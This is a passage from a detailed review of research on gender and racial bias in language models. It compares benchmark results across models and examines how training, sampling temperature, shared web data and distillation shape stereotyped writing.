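If single tests disagree, a broad set of tests might give a steadier ranking. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) ran 14 tests with 60,469 prompts on 12 models from six companies. The tests range from hiring decisions to character sketches and yield 19 measures, each on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The overall averages are very close. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version did best, at 0.13, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, at 0.17. The smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.14. Most models scored close to 0 on hiring and medical questions and much higher on invented characters, so the average depends mainly on how many tests of each kind it includes.

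The creative-writing tests are the most relevant to stories. Three of them asked for a character defined by an occupation, a trait or a motto. Each test measured how unequal the numbers of men and women were and how closely the characters' sexes followed stereotypes. The last two columns show the average of each measure across these three tests for half of the models.

| Model | All 19 measures | Unequal numbers | Stereotyping |
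|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Mistral 7B came closest to equal numbers of men and women but was one of the most stereotyped models, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had the least equal numbers and was among the least stereotyped. Over all 12 models, the rank correlation (tau) between the two measures is −0.38, so models with more equal numbers tend to be more stereotyped. This may be partly because the models wrote too many women, and a model that makes nearly every character a woman can't vary sex much by occupation.

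Pikuliak found a preference for women in other tests too. When asked who was right in a quarrel between a man and a woman, the models tended to pick the woman, though scores ranged from 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.63 in Gemma 2 27B. The models also slightly favored women in hiring.

Pikuliak describes the models as strikingly similar, while Bolzoni and Capraro describe theirs as highly varied. Both can be right because they compared models in different ways. Pikuliak correlated the models' results with one another across the 19 measures, and these correlations will be high if every model does well on hiring and badly on occupations. Bolzoni and Capraro looked at one task at a time and found that the direction of the bias could reverse. They also tested newer models, including two from Chinese companies.

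Pikuliak's test of business writing contradicts some of the evidence on letters. The models wrote reference letters, motivational letters and employee reviews, and every model scored between 0.00 and 0.02. Yet Wan and Chang found that all three models they tested described men as more agentic in letters. The difference is probably due to the measure. Pikuliak counted words from lists of stereotypically male and female terms, and Wan and Chang found that word lists sorted agentic and communal sentences correctly less than half the time. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that the letters treat women and men alike.

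### What do these judgements reveal about writing?

The phrase task is the closest to fiction, because the model invents a person. But the model must name a gender, and the writers it invents are children with dolls and action figures. Google's older models mostly made workers women in stories about jobs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro made only 35% of these children girls. The difference could come from the change of model, the change of subject, or both. Still, it suggests that predicting a model's stories from its answers about toys is risky.

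Models answer the violence question with a single digit, and nobody has shown that those with a large gap on it, such as Qwen3.6, write about women more respectfully in a news article or a letter. The advice that Si and colleagues collected deserves more weight because it is prose on a subject that people do ask chatbots about.

Leniency toward women in that advice may not always benefit them. A reply that attributes a woman's conduct to insecurity and a man's to selfishness blames her less, but it also treats her as less responsible for her actions. This would fit the finding that models describe women as less agentic in letters and biographies, though no study here has tested whether the same models show both patterns.

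Models' bias is less one-sided when they answer ordinary questions. *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) compares how much information four models gave in reply to men's and women's versions of questions about education, jobs, money and health, collected from forums such as Reddit and Quora. The replies to men and women did not differ significantly in any of the four subjects as a whole. They did differ substantially on most individual questions, but some differences favoured the man and others the woman, so they largely cancelled out. A user who asks a single question can still get a less informative reply because of their sex.

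### OpenAI's own fairness tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tests whether ChatGPT's replies change with the user's name. The study covers two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models. Unlike the work of Bolzoni and Capraro, Si and colleagues, and Pikuliak, it includes race. OpenAI acknowledges that the study is mainly about English, that not all users give their name, and that other clues probably affect the replies too.

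OpenAI has kept this approach for newer releases. Its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" as the only test under bias and covers the subject in a page at most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points about the model's safety that the company considers most important, including hacking, jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour. None concerns bias by race or sex, though such an overview doesn't list every test.

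A test that varies the user's name can detect whether a woman named Lakisha gets a worse cover letter than a man named Greg. Like any swap test, it can't show who the model leaves out of its stories, and it could miss the effect of how people write, which mattered more than the name in Van Koevering and Field's emails. A test of ChatGPT alone also can't show whether OpenAI's models are fairer than Meta's or Anthropic's.

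### Best and worst in each comparison

The next table lists the comparisons with an identifiable best and worst model. "Best" means the smallest gap or the weakest stereotyping on that measure, regardless of which sex or race the gap favoured.

| Study and measure | Compared by | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, words in news | Sex and race | ChatGPT | GPT-2 |
| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, pronouns in news | Sex | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 13B |
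| UNESCO, overall bias in two OpenAI models | Sex and race | GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 |
| Shieh and colleagues, number of distinctively Black names | Race | PaLM 2 (mostly one name) | Llama 2 |
| Shieh and colleagues, weaker and stronger roles, without the name Amari | Race | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 |
| Chen and colleagues, men's share of jobs in stories | Sex | Gemma 2 2B | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B |
| Chen and colleagues, match with job stereotypes | Sex | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 2B |
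| Finkley and colleagues, female animals in stories | Sex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium 3.1 |
| Wan and Chang, agency in letters and other texts | Sex and race | ChatGPT | Llama 3 |
| Wan and Chang, the same with an instruction to be fair | Sex and race | Llama 3 | Mistral 7B |
| Rickman, care summaries by two newer models | Sex | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| Pikuliak, average of 19 measures | Sex | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | Llama 3.3 70B |
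| Si and colleagues, full blame for couples | Sex | Kimi 2.5 | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
| Bolzoni and Capraro, children's phrases | Sex | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Bolzoni and Capraro, abuse | Sex | Llama 4 Scout, Copilot and DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |

Meta's models are best in four rows and worst in four. Google's are best in four and worst in five, if Gemma is included. OpenAI's record looks better because its only model ranked worst is GPT-2, from 2019, but its models were not in every comparison, and GPT-5.5 came close to last on abuse, with a gap of 5.06 points.

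### Why the order changes

Some of the reversals come from the choice of measure. In Shieh and colleagues' comparison of stories, Llama 2 ranked last for the number of Black characters but first for how evenly it assigned their roles. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of short stories that differed in the sex of the main character. They counted the pairs in which the two characters got different moral verdicts, and calculated the percentage of those mismatches that favoured the woman. Among the closed models, GPT-4 Turbo had the fewest mismatches but the highest percentage favouring the woman, at 85.09%.

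An invented example shows why the percentage alone misleads. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 pairs:

| | Mismatches | Favour the woman | Favour the man | Tilt | Net advantage for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 14 pairs |
| Model B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 pairs |

Model A has the stronger tilt, but Model B treats five times as many pairs unequally and gives women a larger advantage overall. Ranking the two models by tilt alone would put them in the wrong order for most purposes.

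The version can matter more than the developer. The gap in full blame for couples fell from 32.5 points in Qwen3 to 18.0 in Qwen3.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, from different companies, had equal gaps. Newer versions aren't reliably better. Gemini's gap rose slightly from version 2.5 to version 3, and GPT-5.1 wrote a slightly smaller share of female animals than GPT-4o. Rankings therefore go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the month of Bolzoni and Capraro's paper, so the OpenAI model in that study was no longer the company's newest.

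Products that share a model family can also answer differently because of their settings. Copilot told users that it ran on a model from the GPT-5 family, which includes GPT-5.5. On the violence questions, Copilot always disagreed, while GPT-5.5 mostly accepted violence against men and rejected it against women. Microsoft may have used another version, added its own instructions or filtered the replies. Bolzoni and Capraro can't tell which, since they used both products through the ordinary apps, which makes their results realistic for users but less informative about the underlying models. In Wan and Chang's experiment, adding one sentence asking for fairness to the prompt moved Llama 3 from worst to best.

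The old ranking still circulates without these details. Prabhune and colleagues' review of earlier research summarises the seven-model news study with the line "The least bias was found in ChatGPT", and gives no version or date for the model. Pikuliak warns that researchers may adjust an experiment until it shows bias, and that tests on which models do well are less likely to be published. Published results may therefore make a model look more biased than its full results would, and models that researchers test more often have more chances to do badly.

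There is almost no current ranking of models by how they portray Black people. None of the table's rows that compare models by race includes a model newer than Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Törnberg's 19 models and the 17 in Young and Matthews's pain study are more recent, but those studies measured ratings and treatment decisions, not how the models portray people. McKenna and Tshuma compared stories from four current chatbots, but had too few stories to say whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Copilot treats Black characters best.

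## Does training on human feedback reduce the bias or only hide it?

Training on human feedback can reduce bias or only hide it, depending on the bias and the test, and sometimes it increases bias. In most comparisons of one model before and after further training, the later version shows weaker gender stereotypes. But after the same kind of training, Llama 3 paired the word "black" with unpleasant words more often, unless the prompt made clear it was about people. Fang and colleagues claim that human feedback helps explain why ChatGPT was less biased than other models, but they base this on a much weaker comparison, between two different models.

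If people mostly rate answers to direct questions about race during human-feedback training, a model may learn to answer those questions well without changing what it does elsewhere. A bias is hidden if it disappears from the model's answers to direct questions but still affects other tasks.

### ChatGPT against GPT-3-davinci

Fang and colleagues credit human feedback with reducing bias because ChatGPT scored better than GPT-3-davinci, which they list at the same size but which had no such training. ChatGPT did better on gender words (0.1536 against 0.1686), and the confidence intervals barely overlap, so the gap of 1.5 percentage points is probably real. Davinci did better on gender topics (0.2368 against 0.2452), though that difference could be chance. ChatGPT's largest lead was on sentiment about racial groups (0.1493 against 0.1842), but davinci's score there is based on only 1,349 pairs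 of articles, against 3,581 for ChatGPT.

The two models also differ in other ways. ChatGPT was two years newer, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on examples of how to follow instructions, a separate step from human feedback, while davinci just continued the text of the request. ChatGPT's articles were about 15% longer, which lowers the score slightly by reducing random variation. Any of these differences could account for some of the 1.5 points, and the study can't separate their effects.

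### What happened when the instructions were sexist?

Fang and colleagues then repeated the experiment but also told the models to write from an openly sexist point of view. ChatGPT refused 89.13% of these requests, and the other six models refused none. For the articles the models did write, the table shows how often the share of female topics was smaller than in the originals.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Sexist prompt | Number of such articles, sexist prompt |
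|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25.86% | 59.97% | 388 |
| GPT-3-curie | 29.97% | 33.83% | 1,284 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 28.74% | 31.72% | 1,544 |
| Cohere | 29.92% | 31.16% | 1,763 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.91% | 30.70% | 1,826 |
| Grover | 37.60% | 38.30% | 2,191 |
| GPT-2 | 41.33% | 45.29% | 2,453 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT writes more biased text than the other models once a sexist prompt gets past its screening. But ChatGPT's 59.97% comes from only 647 articles, the ones it didn't refuse to write. It may have refused some subjects more readily than others, so the headlines it accepted may not resemble the full set. This selection alone could in principle produce the whole rise, because ChatGPT had already written 1,361 articles with a smaller share of female topics under ordinary prompts. That is very unlikely, but Fang and colleagues don't rule it out by comparing the same headlines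 with and without the sexist prompt.

The last column, however, shows that someone who sent all 8,629 sexist requests to each model would get far fewer articles with reduced female topics from ChatGPT than from any other model, because ChatGPT refused so many of the requests.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden bias, because a model that writes sexist text on request would not necessarily write it unasked. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed this instruction more closely than the base models did.

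### Passing direct questions and failing indirect ones

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that bias can be hidden. The researchers first gave GPT-4 some standard bias tests, which it nearly passed. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

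The researchers then tested eight models with a version of the Implicit Association Test. In the original test, people sort words and faces as fast as they can, and psychologists compare how long different pairings take. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the score, which in words is:

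bias = stereotypical share of the first label's words + stereotypical share of the second label's words − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model gave every word the stereotypical label. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects. It gave seven the label "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven the label "boy", five of them in science and mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (Bai and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "250% more likely" to link science with boys, but five is 2.5 times two, or 150% more.) In another answer, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

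On average, the models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and those about race were the strongest. Larger models tended to show more bias, while Llama 2's smallest chat model showed much less. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the test on newer models with medical stereotypes and again found stronger bias for race than for gender, with average scores of 0.61 and 0.40. GPT-4o scored 0.45 overall and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22.

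These scores partly reflect the design of the test. The model has to choose a label for "physics", and its only basis for choosing is what people conventionally associate with girls and boys. A model may therefore reproduce a stereotype in this test that it would not use in a letter. The racial scores are also much lower with African names than with the word "black", which matters because stories and letters use names.

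Bai and colleagues' second test is closer to writing. GPT-4 invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It was more likely to give Julia the wedding workshop. After writing profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, it more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's. The models refused to decide in about 20% of these tests but never refused the word-list tests.

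This is good evidence that a model can pass direct tests and still assign roles by stereotype, just as models that praise Black people when asked about them can still judge African American English harshly. It can't show what human feedback contributed, because all eight models were trained versions, and their base models might have been more biased, less biased or the same.

### Do reasoning models work harder against a stereotype?

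Some newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the length of those steps as a substitute for reaction time. Each prompt gave the model a rule, such as "men go with career and women with family" or the reverse, and then a name to sort. The rule determined the answer, so the researchers measured only how many tokens the model used to reach it. A positive difference means that the model wrote more when the rule broke the stereotype:

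extra effort = average tokens under the stereotype-breaking rule − average tokens under the stereotypical rule

They tested o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the ten tests, o3-mini used 53.33% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule broke the usual association. All the models except Claude used significantly more tokens in the three gender tests and in two of the three race tests. In the third race test, which used another set of names, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b showed no significant difference.

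Claude did the reverse in all six of these tests, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials 1,672 times in its reasoning, so it often recognised what kind of test this was. Lee and Lai think its safety training probably explains the reversal, but the content of the reasoning isn't enough to tell whether they are right. Claude mentioned the test more often when the rule went against the stereotype, but wrote more overall when the rule matched the stereotype.

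Refusals, which the main comparison left out, also differed, and almost all of them came from the tests on race. Claude refused 21.33% of all its tasks, usually when the rule paired Black names with unpleasant words. o3-mini refused 5.89%, but 85% of those refusals came under stereotype-breaking rules, which paired Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. It therefore refused more often to label White names unpleasant than to label Black names unpleasant, which is a more direct sign of bias than the token counts.

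The token counts are harder to interpret, because all five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which is not social discrimination. Unfamiliar pairings may simply take more steps, and the models still followed the rule. Lee and Lai did not test whether a model that uses more tokens also writes worse stories or letters about women, and they had no base models for comparison.

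*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced some of the biased associations in Bai and colleagues' word-list test, but made no significant difference in the medical version of the test.

### Has the training gone too far?

The opposite complaint is that human feedback has made models favour women. The main evidence for this comes from the children's phrases in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*. The table gives each OpenAI model's inclusivity index (higher means less stereotyped). GPT-5.5's figures are from Bolzoni and Capraro.

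| Model | Girls' phrases | Boys' phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 |

GPT-3.5 attributed more than half of the boys' phrases to girls. In one phrase, the child had drawn a self-portrait of a boy with blond curls, yet GPT-3.5 attributed it to a girl in nine of ten runs. When it was asked to explain those nine answers, five of the explanations included the word "diversity". Fulgu and Capraro infer that human feedback probably caused the pattern, because base models usually lean towards stereotypes and efforts to include women in male roles have been stronger than efforts to include men in female roles.

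Fulgu and Capraro's inference is plausible, but they did not test a base model, and a model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable evidence of what produced it. Human feedback does not inevitably produce the pattern, which shrank with each version in the table and was gone by GPT-5.5. GPT-4 also rated abusing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as less acceptable than abusing a man. Like the biases that Bai and colleagues studied, this preference did not appear when Fulgu and Capraro asked the model directly to rank moral violations. Indirect tests can therefore reveal bias for or against a group.

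*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Gemma, on three decision tasks. It detected 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. The 43 results are not independent, since some measure the same bias in the same model in different ways. The paper suggests that overcorrection may be the cause, but says that a proper test would need to compare a base model with its trained counterpart.

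### The same model before and after

OpenAI can make such comparisons with its own models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the full study behind its test of users' names, compares four ChatGPT models before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions had already learned from examples to follow instructions, so this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than Fang and colleagues' does.

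The researchers gave the models the same request from users with typically female and typically male names. GPT-4o then judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Chance will sometimes produce the opposite pair, so the score subtracts those:

net harmful stereotypes = rate of stereotypical pairs − rate of reversed pairs

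Reinforcement learning reduced harmful gender stereotypes in all 19 categories of request, which included stories, recommendation letters, cover letters and performance reviews. Across the tasks and models, the score after reinforcement learning was about a fifth of the score before it (the slope of the fitted line was 0.21). GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed well with people's, with a correlation of 0.86.

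This is the strongest evidence that the training reduces bias in ordinary writing, but Eloundou and colleagues note that other safety measures added at the same stage may account for some of the reduction. Part of it may also come from the finished model being better at answering questions. Given the prompt "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini wrote about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and about chromosomes for one named Anthony, while the finished model answered 11 for both. The before-and-after comparison did not cover race and, like any swap test, can't show whom the stories leave out.

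*How far can bias go?* (2024) traced how often men and women appear in the training data of OLMo 7B, an open model, and in text from its base version and two versions with further training. The base model largely mirrored the balance of men and women in its original data, while the later versions included more women in most occupations. The examples used to teach the model to follow instructions were still 61% male, but more balanced than the original data. In the next stage, the model learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, and the rejected ones contained more stereotypes. Learning to avoid such answers may have led the model to include more women, even if nobody chose the pairs for that purpose. The increase is consistent with recent models' stories about jobs, in which most characters are women.

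Smaller comparisons show that the result depends on the model and the measure. *Bias A-head?* (2023) reported a gender bias score of 0.27 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.18 for the chat version. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) found that further training moved some Llama models closer to real-world statistics on gender but moved Qwen2 further away, because Qwen2 began to give answers that went against the stereotype. A score that measured only distance from equal treatment would have shown more bias in Qwen2 but not its direction.

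Further training can also hide a preference by teaching a model not to answer. In *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024), models with further training often chose "unknown" when a question was ambiguous, which made them look neutral. In a different test without that option, the stereotyped preferences returned, especially in small models. Something similar may happen in stories about animals, where models often avoid pronouns but mostly choose "he" when they use one.

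### More confident answers

One early result went against the general trend. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found higher gender bias scores for occupations after human-feedback training. Their explanation is that the training made the models' choices less varied, as lowering the temperature setting does:

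new probability = p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all options

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model calls a nurse "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the share of "she" to 91%, so the model writes about fewer male nurses without any further training. The researchers found that a model without human-feedback training, run at about that temperature, had nearly the same bias scores as a model with it. Human feedback can therefore exaggerate an existing preference by making a model more consistent, even if the people rating its answers don't share that preference.

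### Llama 3 and the word "black"

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison for race. It used two kinds of prompt to test the base version of Llama 3 70B and the version with further training. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. Indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the direct statements and, on the indirect prompts, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

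| Prompt | Base model, answers biased against "black" | Trained model, answers biased against "black" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Indirect pairing, described as colours | Not given | 93.6% |
| Indirect pairing, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | Not given | 38.5% |

Sun and colleagues think that the trained model treats "black" as a colour in the indirect prompts, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism has no effect. To test this, they copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal numbers for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a word meant a race or a colour. The numbers from the trained version shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base version hardly favoured either. The researchers then trained the model further on 431 examples in which the two words clearly referred to race. This reduced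 the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%, which supports their explanation.

It is less clear that the first round of training strengthened a racial prejudice. The base model's 49.6% on direct statements is about what random answers would give, and base models often misunderstand instructions, so some of the change in both rows may come from the trained model understanding the task. The researchers also had the models always give their most likely answer, so a slight but consistent preference for one pairing could produce a figure close to 100%. English has also long used "black" for gloom and danger, so a link between the colour and "horrible" is not necessarily about people.

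In the test with names, which is the most relevant to letters and stories, the trained model leaned slightly against the stereotype. But most 2023 chat models portrayed Black characters as subordinate despite their human-feedback training, so this result doesn't guarantee fair stories.

None of these studies compared how often Black characters appear, or the roles they get, in stories by a base model and its trained version. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, but they measured group loyalty in general. They found that nearly all the base models but only some of the trained ones favoured the speaker's group when completing sentences such as "We are". Researchers could test the portrayal of Black characters directly with open models such as OLMo and Llama. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so both versions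 would need to continue the same opening sentences, as GPT-3 did in Lucy and Bamman's study.

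## Why do systems trained by different companies share the pattern?

The most likely reason is that companies train their models on similar web text, which already ties women to certain jobs and mentions them less often than men. Models also exaggerate whatever is most common and learn from each other's output, and their developers test for the same few cases, all of which probably adds to the effect. But recent models differ, and some lean in opposite directions. For gender, the evidence suggests that web text largely determines which jobs a model links with women, while later training has more influence on how many women it writes about. The causes of the pattern for Black people are less certain because researchers have seldom traced it to the training text.

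### Similar text with the same skew

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It supplied 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 and 82% for the first LLaMA, according to OpenAI's and Meta's papers on the models. The LLaMA figure includes C4, a cleaned-up version of the archive. The companies used different years and filters, so these figures don't show how many pages the two models had in common. OpenAI published no such breakdown for GPT-4.

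Researchers can examine the training text of the open model OLMo 7B because its developer released it, in a collection called Dolma. *How far can bias go?* sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The paper also cites a finding that women are the subject of fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies.

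Age is a better test than occupation of whether a skew like this just reflects the real world. Most carpenters are men, but the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women nevertheless looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. Text had the same skew. In GPT-2 Large, the second-largest version of GPT-2, the more strongly a role such as "intern" or "chairman" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87 over 3,495 roles). Eight other language models had similar associations.

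The researchers then had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. The prompts used 16 male and female names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's sex itself, the men were still 1.3 years older. It also gave older applicants higher scores, and scores rose more with age for men than for women, although young women scored higher than young men.

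ChatGPT can't have learned this gap from accurate employment figures, so it probably learned it from skewed text. But Guilbeault and colleagues did not trace the gap to particular documents, and they tested only one ChatGPT model.

An experiment that changes the training text is stronger evidence about causes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 small models whose developers had trained them in the same way on different mixtures of text. Each model's score was based on how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence with a stereotype than to a paired sentence with the opposite, so 50% means no preference. The models had broadly similar biases. In one series, which mixed two collections of text in different proportions, scores on one test ranged only from 61.0% to 63.5%. Two companies could therefore end up with similar biases without using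 any of the same pages, as long as their text came from the same kinds of source.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether a model's bias follows the words that appear together in its training text. They measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

If "nurse" appears in 1 sentence in 1,000 and "she" in 1 in 10, unrelated use would put them together in 1 sentence in 10,000. If they appear together in 3 in 10,000, the ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is positive. For most types of bias, the models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words had a higher PMI than those of its opposite. This link appeared early in training, as the models learned to predict ordinary text. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training.

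*StereoTales* (2026), a study of stories by 23 models in ten languages, found that the same harmful stereotypes recurred in models from different companies but changed with the language of the prompt. One would expect this if models learned stereotypes from the text of each language.

Skewed web text does not seem to be the whole explanation, since it should make base models consistently write about too few women. The first OLMo did, but OLMo 3 did not. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that when prompts did not give a worker's sex, even the base version of OLMo 3 gave nearly all of 84 occupations a higher share of women than they have in the US workforce. The first OLMo was tested in a different study with different prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. Newer web pages also contain text written by chatbots,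 so a recent base model may have learned some of their habits.

### From 30% to none

A model can write about fewer women than its training text does. Suppose that a certain type of character is female in 30% of the training text, and that the model has learned this figure exactly. If it chooses "she" or "he" at random in those proportions, 300 of every 1,000 characters will be women. If it always picks the likelier word, none will be. The temperature setting covers the range in between:

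| Temperature | Female characters |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 34% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1% |
| Always the likelier word | 0% |

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) found exaggeration of this sort in four models, which all behaved alike. The researchers asked questions such as who was late in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. With "she" in the sentence, the models were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job, and with "he" they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the male one. These preferences were stronger than job statistics or people's own stereotypes would justify. When asked the same question three times, the models gave the same answer each time in 90% of cases, so a mild association could have become a nearly fixed answer.

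At first sight, the animal stories contradict this explanation, because Finkley and colleagues found that temperature made no major difference to the animals' sex. But they tested a narrow range, from 0.75 to 1.25 for most models. The formula predicts only small changes over that range. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 matches the average for the six models and treats the animal's sex as a single choice:

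| Temperature | Neutral | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 55% | 41% | 4% |

No share changes by more than about 6 points, so the finding is weak evidence against amplification. But it does show that somewhat more randomness would not add the missing female animals.

Gadhia and colleagues tested a wider range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.0, and found a larger effect. Their estimates imply that the odds of a female character at 1.0 were only about 40% of the odds at 0.2. Lower temperatures produced more female characters, which makes sense if the model already leaned towards women for many of the jobs. Amplification exaggerates an existing preference for either sex, but it can't explain where the preference came from.

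Training may also exaggerate the bias in the data. *How far can bias go?* found that the balance of male and female words for an occupation was on average 25 percentage points from an even split in Dolma and 35 points in the base model's output. Changing the sampling settings made little practical difference. However, the study counted words within sentences for Dolma and across whole answers for the model, leaving out answers that mentioned both sexes. This difference could explain some of the extra 10 points.

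### Learning from another model

Developers often train a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher), a method called distillation. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was important in training DeepSeek's model, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was one of the teachers. The paper focuses on how a student can inherit its teacher's errors, which more data does not necessarily remove. A gender bias could pass from one company's model to another's in the same way.

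Models can also influence each other through preference data. The developers of OLMo 7B trained one version on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated. The accepted answers were less dominated by male words than the rejected ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%. If several companies use ratings from the same model, their models may all learn its preferences, including any preference for female characters. This would help explain why women are the majority in stories about jobs by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

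The copying is not reliable, though. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias and found that students often did not inherit the improvement. Many relied more than their teachers on misleading patterns in the data. Distillation worked best when teacher and student were similar in size, so a small model trained by a corrected large one may still be biased.

OLMo 3 also shows how hard it is to find the cause in the tuning data. Gadhia and colleagues compared the base model with the versions that came after each of three later stages of training. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of a female character had doubled:

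| Stage of training | Odds ratio compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of following instructions | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Word counts in the first stage's example answers can't explain the rise alone. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in the main test were associated with men. If a model moved from an even split to match those word counts, 52% of its characters would be women, compared with 70% for an odds ratio of 2.31.

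The researchers describe a steady increase from stage to stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the later steps are uncertain. A change in prompt may also have contributed to the rise at the first step, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction to write about someone. Still, a model can evidently write about many more women without a large surplus of female words in its examples.

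### Do different models make the same mistakes?

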